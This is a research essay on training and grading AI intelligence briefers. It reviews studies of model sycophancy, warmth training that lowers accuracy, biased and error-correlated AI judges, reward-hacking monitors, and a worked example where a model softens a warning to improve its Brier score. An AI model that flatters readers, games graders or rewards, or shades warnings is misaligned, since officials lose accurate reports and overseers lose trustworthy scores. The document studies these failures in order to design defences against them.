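These experiments used small models, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in current commercial ones. They suggested an answer that differed from the model's own and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

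Opus hardly distinguished between the source and the user. Its odds of following the source were about 1.4 times its odds of following the user, while for Sonnet the ratio was about 14. Some of the difference may come from how confident each model was in its first answer. Even so, an agency that chose the model with the lower sycophancy score might get one that is simply stubborn.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar side effect when they used instructions. Models told not to defer to the user also became less willing to follow the reliable source, which the instruction had not mentioned. Across the commercial models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in following the source correlated at 0.87.

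They also deleted 1,000 weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from each of two small open models. They chose the weights using only examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and the models kept their general abilities, but the models also corrected fewer of their mistakes when a reliable source pointed them out. When the team instead chose weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

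In one test, they told the commercial models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief still shifted the answers by about as much as before. An analyst who softens her judgments out of fear should speak more freely in private, but these models seem to have given the user's claim too much weight whoever was reading, so hiding their answers from the user would do little to correct the problem.

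### Changing the tone without changing the finding

How harsh a briefing sounds doesn't show how much it disagrees with its reader. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether pressure changes what a model reports or only how it sounds. They wrote summaries of four invented studies: one with a real effect, one with an apparent effect that the length of the responses explained, one large enough to show that there was probably no effect, and one too small to show anything. They asked a model to report on each study neutrally, with complete honesty, with brutal criticism, or while searching for any sign of significance. Another model then judged the 480 reports.

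| Study | Wrong finding, brutal criticism | Wrong finding, search for significance | Altered tone, brutal criticism | Altered tone, search for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 97% | 3% | 100% | 47% |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 83% | 13% |
| No effect, large study | 7% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Study too small to tell | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Tone changed much more widely than findings did. The second study is the clearest example. No version of the request made the model misreport it, but brutal criticism changed the tone of 83% of the reports. The paper's abstract says this study almost entirely blocked both kinds of shift, which is true of the findings but not of the tone.

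The errors about the smallest study are more surprising. When asked to look for significance, the model mostly didn't claim any. Instead, it reported that there was credibly no effect, although the study was too small to support either conclusion. A model that has learned to resist a request can overshoot and give a wrong answer that its reader didn't want.

Asking for complete honesty didn't clearly help. On the smallest study, 4 of 30 reports had the wrong finding after this request, compared with 1 of 30 after the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the reports written after the honesty request averaged 1.6 hedging words instead of 6.8, although the evidence was just as weak, so an official who demands a frank answer may get one that sounds surer but is no more accurate.

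These results need some caution because the paper doesn't name the model it tested, and its requests for one-sided criticism could reasonably lead a model to think it should argue a case. The label for altered tone was also meant only for correct findings, but the judge often applied it to incorrect ones. The tone figures are therefore most useful in the rows where the findings were right.

### Can training for tone change the facts?

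If tone and content were separate, a developer could make a model friendlier without making it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts, then trained the five models on the rewrites.

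The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Of the emotions, sadness reduced accuracy the most. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

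Any retraining can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models stayed about the same or fell. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an agency that ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Asking a model to be warm without retraining it had smaller and less consistent effects.

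It isn't clear why this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one also learns the other. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist might offer, but haven't shown that this works.

A plain style is probably safest for an AI briefer, since officials don't need comforting. But the study didn't measure whether cold models still accept good corrections, so an agency would have to check that. The agency should also be careful with "empathetic" or "engaging" general-purpose models, even if it tells them to be neutral.

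### When experts differ and there is no answer key

Most of this training, like the penalty for agreement proposed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, relies on questions with known answers. Many intelligence questions have no known answer yet, and good analysts disagree about them.

Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves right. This is fair to the model, and trainers don't have to wait for the outcome. But they still have to say how strong the support was, and the paper leaves open how much weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise.

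Trainers could ask experts about the evidence instead of the conclusion. Suppose three experts accept the starting estimate of 30% for the militia claim but disagree about the new report. One thinks the report is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, another thinks four times, and the third thinks eight times.

| Likelihood ratio the expert gives the report | Estimate that follows |
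|---|---|
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 77% |

Any estimate between 46% and 77% is then defensible, and a trainer could penalise the model only for going outside that range. Training it to match the average would teach it to be more precise than the experts are. Its answer should also include the assumption its estimate depends on, so that an official who considers the source more reliable can adjust the number.

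A wide range leaves room for sycophancy. The model could give 77% to an official who hopes the claim is true and 46% to one who hopes it is false, and both answers would fall within the range. Trainers therefore need a second rule, that the estimate must not change with the reader's wishes when the evidence is the same. They can check this without knowing which expert is right by asking the same question under opposite pressures, as SWAY does. The two officials should still get different answers if one adds a fact that the other doesn't have.

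Some disagreements are about the stakes rather than the evidence. Two experts may agree on a probability while only one thinks it high enough to justify sanctions. A likelihood ratio can't settle that disagreement. A model that lowered its estimate because it thought sanctions unwise would be withholding its judgment for a purpose, like the analysts Barry Zulauf described.

### A warranted objection or a habit?

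Whether a model has been trained to disagree or ordered to, an official can't tell from one objection if the evidence prompted it. He needs to know how much more often the model objects when the evidence warrants it than when it doesn't.

Staff could measure this with pairs of test files. One file in each pair contains a credible report against the official's view, and the other contains a report on the same subject that is irrelevant to that view. The results for these two models are invented.

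| | Objects when the file contains contrary evidence | Objects when it does not | Likelihood ratio of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Contrary model | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Suppose an official who hasn't read the file thinks there is a 30% chance it contains something serious against his view. An objection from the selective model should raise that to 63%, and one from the contrary model only to 34%. The contrary model catches more of the problems, but he learns almost nothing from its objections. He would learn more if it raised no objection, since it objects to nearly everything.

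These rates measure whether a model responds to evidence, not whether its conclusions are true, and they apply only to files like those in the test. Staff should include contrary reports from poor sources, which warrant a small change rather than a full objection, and repeat the test after every round of training. A developer who keeps rewarding resistance to pressure could turn the first model into the second while the model's sycophancy score keeps improving.

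## Can graders other than the reader keep an AI briefer honest?

Honesty rewards and training in disagreement both depend on a score, and whoever gives the score largely decides what the model learns. If the official who reads the briefings also grades them, the model can score higher by agreeing with him. A separate grader removes that incentive only if it is independent. It must gain nothing from pleasing the reader, and it must not share the briefer's errors, because it would then reward them. Nobody who dislikes its scores should be able to replace it.

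A grader can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A retired ambassador may not want to please the minister, yet may hold the same mistaken view of a country as the analysts whose papers trained the model.

### Experts who are not the audience

An agency could show experts two briefings based on the same evidence and ask which is better. Training a reward model on their choices would be ordinary approval-based training, with experts instead of the reader giving the approval.

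The multiplication that made a slight preference for agreement so harmful now favors correction. Suppose experts choose a briefing that corrects a reader's mistake over one that agrees with it 70% of the time. Correction then has a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.25, a model that agreed with such mistakes 30% of the time before training would agree with them only about 1% of the time afterwards.

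Expert graders have less effect if the developer also keeps the readers' approval in the reward. If readers favour agreement by 0.5 and the two rewards count equally, the model still agrees with them about 18% of the time. The experts' grades need about 37% of the weight just to stop agreement from rising.

Experts with clearances can notice that a briefing on sanctions leaves out the foreign lender who will cover the government's losses. But they can't correct a mistake they all share. In 2002, experts from the agencies that held the majority view would have approved the claim that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges, and training on their preference would have made an AI briefer almost always repeat it. The panel would have needed someone from the Energy Department, which disagreed with the claim.

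The experts should not know who the reader is, since a grader who sees that a briefing is for the president can guess which answer he would like. Experts are also expensive. If three of them each spend half an hour per pair on 2,000 pairs of briefings, the grading takes 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work, so developers have a strong reason to use AI judges.

### AI models as judges

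An AI judge reads a briefing and a set of instructions and returns a score, which the developer can use directly as a reward. The judge can check thousands of times a day whether a cited report supports a sentence. It can detect an omission only if it also has the files the briefer worked from.

An AI judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by asking them to judge each item twice, with opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. All 14 contradicted themselves on some items. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did so about 6% of the time, the largest open models 7% or 8%, and the smallest Llama model 66%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's towards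 no. A developer can ask both questions and discard contradictory verdicts, but the consistent verdicts that remain can still be wrong.

The reader's opinion can also reach the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could inspect the record of another system's work, and found that a note asserting a verdict still swayed them. A note stating that a fault was present had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. The effect was largest when the note attributed the claim to an expert in the field, and it grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". On four of the five datasets, it was easier to make the judge condemn sound work than approve flawed work. If an agency's grading file includes a message that the minister's office considers a briefing definitely wrong, an honest briefing could lose its reward. The agency should keep readers' reactions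 out of the file.

Information about the author can have a similar effect. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) covers 192,000 assessments by four models. The models agreed closely when they didn't know where a statement came from, but much less when told it came from another model or a person of a given nationality.

An AI judge's scores can change with what it is told will follow from them, even though it has no job to lose. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses the same and varied one sentence about what would follow from the verdict. The judges were more lenient when the sentence mentioned consequences, and their written reasoning did not acknowledge its effect. A developer should therefore not tell a judge that a low score will cause a model to be withdrawn, and can't rely on the judge's reasoning to reveal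 this leniency.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

Developers often use a model to grade others from the same company or family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for favouritism with criteria that software can verify, such as an instruction to use no commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass an answer that had failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On a programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so this ratio comes from few mistakes. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harder on its own medical answers than on those of unrelated models. A vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

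Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a smaller effect between models in the same family. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models and never had a judge grade its own answers. On average, each family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, which may explain much of the difference. The order of the answers affected judgments more than family did, since judges picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order.

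A good objection to some of this research is that a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at judging other answers to it, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), comparing each judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for another model's. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

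For someone training a briefer, though, it hardly matters whether the judge favours a related model or shares its mistake, because the wrong briefing earns the reward either way.

### How many independent judges are there in a panel?

A developer might hope to solve this by having several models vote. That works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if one judge's error makes another's no more likely and 1 if they always err together. They then estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

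effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent ones. However many such judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. The first three rows below come from Hossain and colleagues and all use the same 400 pairs of answers.

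| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |
| Kohli's nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |

The small models made fairly different mistakes, but they made far too many for that independence to compensate. The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared a large part of their errors even though they came from three different companies. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8%, so when one makes a mistake, the other makes it too about 60%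 of the time.

These studies measured errors shared between judges. If a briefer and its grader shared errors to the same extent, the grader would approve about 60% of the briefer's mistakes, whereas an independent grader of equal accuracy would approve 8%. An agency could measure its own grader's approval rate directly by using old questions with known answers.

Agreement among the judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct. The same formula gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for the annotators. Those figures are slightly too high, since the annotators'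 own majority defined the right answers, but they suggest that human graders are more varied than the judges.

A panel of AI judges may share more errors as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, as were models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model. Voting hid correct minority answers, much as coordinating an intelligence assessment can hide a dissent. An agency that uses a panel should keep each judge's score and have a person review the disagreements.

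### A grader that stays reliable during training

A grader can be accurate when training starts and become less so as the model adapts to it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) studied this in monitors, which check for a particular kind of misbehaviour during training and trigger a penalty. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, they trained a small model on programming tasks whose scoring had a loophole. They compared realistic monitors with simulated ones that were right 70% or 90% of the time and wrong at random otherwise. The simulated monitors did at least as well as realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

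Random errors give a model no pattern to learn, but a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. Robustness and uncorrelated errors can therefore matter more than initial accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and no developer can get a monitor whose errors are truly random. But the researchers used their findings to build better monitors for two other tasks. In one, a medical chat, the model could earn reward by following a patient's mistaken suggestion. Some of the new monitors made it do so less.

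An agency should therefore test its grader on fresh briefings throughout training. Human experts could score a small random sample each week, and the agency could stop training if their scores began to diverge from the grader's.

### Training on what actually happened

A developer can also wait and score a forecast against the outcome. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 2,113 past questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on public events. For each question, the model could search for material published before a cutoff date and then gave a probability. Its reward was one minus the Brier score.

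They tested it on 265 later questions. None of the models in the table could see the market price.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model finished ahead of every leading model they tested, but its lead over Opus was tiny for a test of 265 questions, and answering 50% to every question would have beaten both. The model's calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

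When the models could see the market price, their scores moved close to the market's, and none reliably beat it. An AI briefer that can see the agencies' agreed estimate could likewise score well by repeating it, which is another reason to collect the model's answer before it sees the estimate.

Earlier work had better scores, but on different questions, so the scores can't be compared. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, giving them news articles published before each prediction. Seven runs combined scored 0.190 and earned a 10% return in simulated betting. This is good evidence that training on outcomes can produce a useful forecaster.

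### Waiting for the answer

Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days before the answer was known. A national estimate may concern events five years away, and the agency will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

A single outcome is also as poor a measure of a model's reasoning as of an analyst's. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

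*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the wait by having an AI judge grade the forecaster's research without knowing the outcome. The judge scored 15 items, including the reliability of sources and whether the evidence justified each change in probability. If the forecaster invented a fact, its reward became −1. On 126 Polymarket questions, a model that had already learned from examples improved its Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147 after this training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205 with simpler tools, and the market scored 0.134. A second training algorithm with the same judge improved the score only to 0.160, so the result may depend on more than the grading.

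They checked 150 forecasts by AI systems and found that those with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They take this to mean that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. It could equally mean that the flaws they counted don't matter much for accuracy, a long-standing worry about grading analysts on their method. An agency could have an AI judge score every forecast right away, and later use the outcomes to check whether the forecasts it scored highly were more accurate.

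### The questions that never enter the training set

Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with at least $5,000 in bets and a market probability between 10% and 90%. About 40% of these questions concerned politics, and 34% concerned finance or cryptocurrency. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) excluded every question with an ambiguous outcome.

These are sensible choices for an experiment, but they leave out much of what intelligence agencies do. Few people bet on whether a general is secretly talking to a rival, and the answer may never become known. The price filter also removes every event that the crowd thought very unlikely but that happened. Warning analysts are employed to catch those surprises, and a model trained without such events could learn that the common view is never badly wrong.

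Someone who wants a particular result can also influence it by choosing the questions. An agency that trains its briefer only on predictions about other governments will never penalise it for being too optimistic about its own government's policies. Whoever chooses the questions should therefore disclose the selection rule, at least to overseers, and apply it before the outcomes are known.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

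A good warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strait has a 70% chance of closing if nobody acts. Officials will send ships if the briefing puts the chance at 60% or more, and the ships will reduce the chance to 10%. The model writing the briefing has all of this information.

| Chance stated in the briefing | Do officials act? | Actual chance of a closure | Model's expected Brier score |
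|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 10% | 0.45 |
| 60% | Yes | 10% | 0.34 |
| 59% | No | 70% | 0.22 |

The honest warning gets the worst score. The model scores best by stating 59%, just below the level at which officials would act, and the strait then probably closes. The model has learned to soften a warning because it was rewarded for accuracy, even though no reader wanted this and the same formula normally rewards honesty.

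The problem disappears if nobody acts on the forecasts used for training. A model that practises on past questions can't change their outcomes, and an agency can keep forecasts on current questions sealed until they resolve. But historical outcomes include the effects of warnings that worked. If governments often prevented the attacks their analysts warned about, a model could learn that strong warning signs usually aren't followed by an attack, and reassure its reader when action is needed.

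An agency could instead ask for two probabilities, one if officials act and one if they don't, and score the one that applies. This would also make the briefing more useful. It is only a partial solution because the model can still influence which answer gets scored. Experts would also have to judge whether the government's response changed the outcome, and some would want to credit the government for any disaster that didn't happen.

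### Who appoints the grader?

Even a competent grader is of little use if the people it embarrasses can dismiss it. The developer, the agency that buys the model or an outside auditor could be in charge of the grader.

| Who controls the grader | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can examine the model and its training | A bad score may cost it a contract |
| Purchasing agency | Has the secret files and the real briefings | Its head may be the reader |
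| Outside auditor | Neither sells nor reads the briefings | Others can withdraw its access or its fee |

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gave purchasing agencies part of the grader's role. It tells them to buy only language models that are truth-seeking, meaning that they answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, meaning that they are nonpartisan tools. If an agency ends a contract because the developer broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the developer pays for removing the model.

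The truth-seeking principle is close to what an AI briefer needs. But the neutrality principle is aimed at slants that developers deliberately put into a model, and it makes an exception for judgments that the user's prompt calls for. It therefore does little about a model that slants its briefings towards the reader. Enforcement is also a problem, because the developer now has a financial reason to please the agency, and officials may regard an unwelcome finding as biased. The CIA's retractions show how much doubt a charge of bias can leave when nobody publishes the grades behind it.

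The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies largely on documents from the developer, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and on a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The documents can help a later investigator, but they provide no scores for briefings. User reports, like complaints to an ombudsman, would come mainly from readers who disliked a briefing. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not cover many of the briefers that matter most here.

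Outside evaluators are the obvious alternative. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The commitments were part of a debate about the pace of AI development and were not designed for intelligence briefings. Evaluators inside a company could still check things a customer can't, such as whether readers' approval influences the honesty reward. Their independence would depend on who pays them, whether they can publish without permission and who can end the arrangement.

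Outside auditors aren't a sufficient safeguard if the developer can choose among them. Suppose each of five firms has a 20% chance of passing a slanted model, independently of the others. A developer that hires all five and publishes only the best report can publish a pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

Splitting the work would reduce these risks. The agency could supply the secret files, the developer could provide access to the model, and an auditor with a fixed term could choose the test questions and the graders. An inspector general or a congressional committee could appoint the auditor, who should not report to the official whose briefings are under review. ODNI's ombudsman does report to that official when a complaint concerns the daily brief. Politicians on a committee have preferences too, so the appointment should need support from both parties.

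The auditor will sometimes have good reason to replace a grader, such as a better model becoming available. Before the change, the old and new graders should score the same few hundred briefings, including some that experts have found to be slanted. If the new grader passes many slanted briefings that the old one failed, overseers will know that the next rise in the briefer's scores may be due only to the change of grader.
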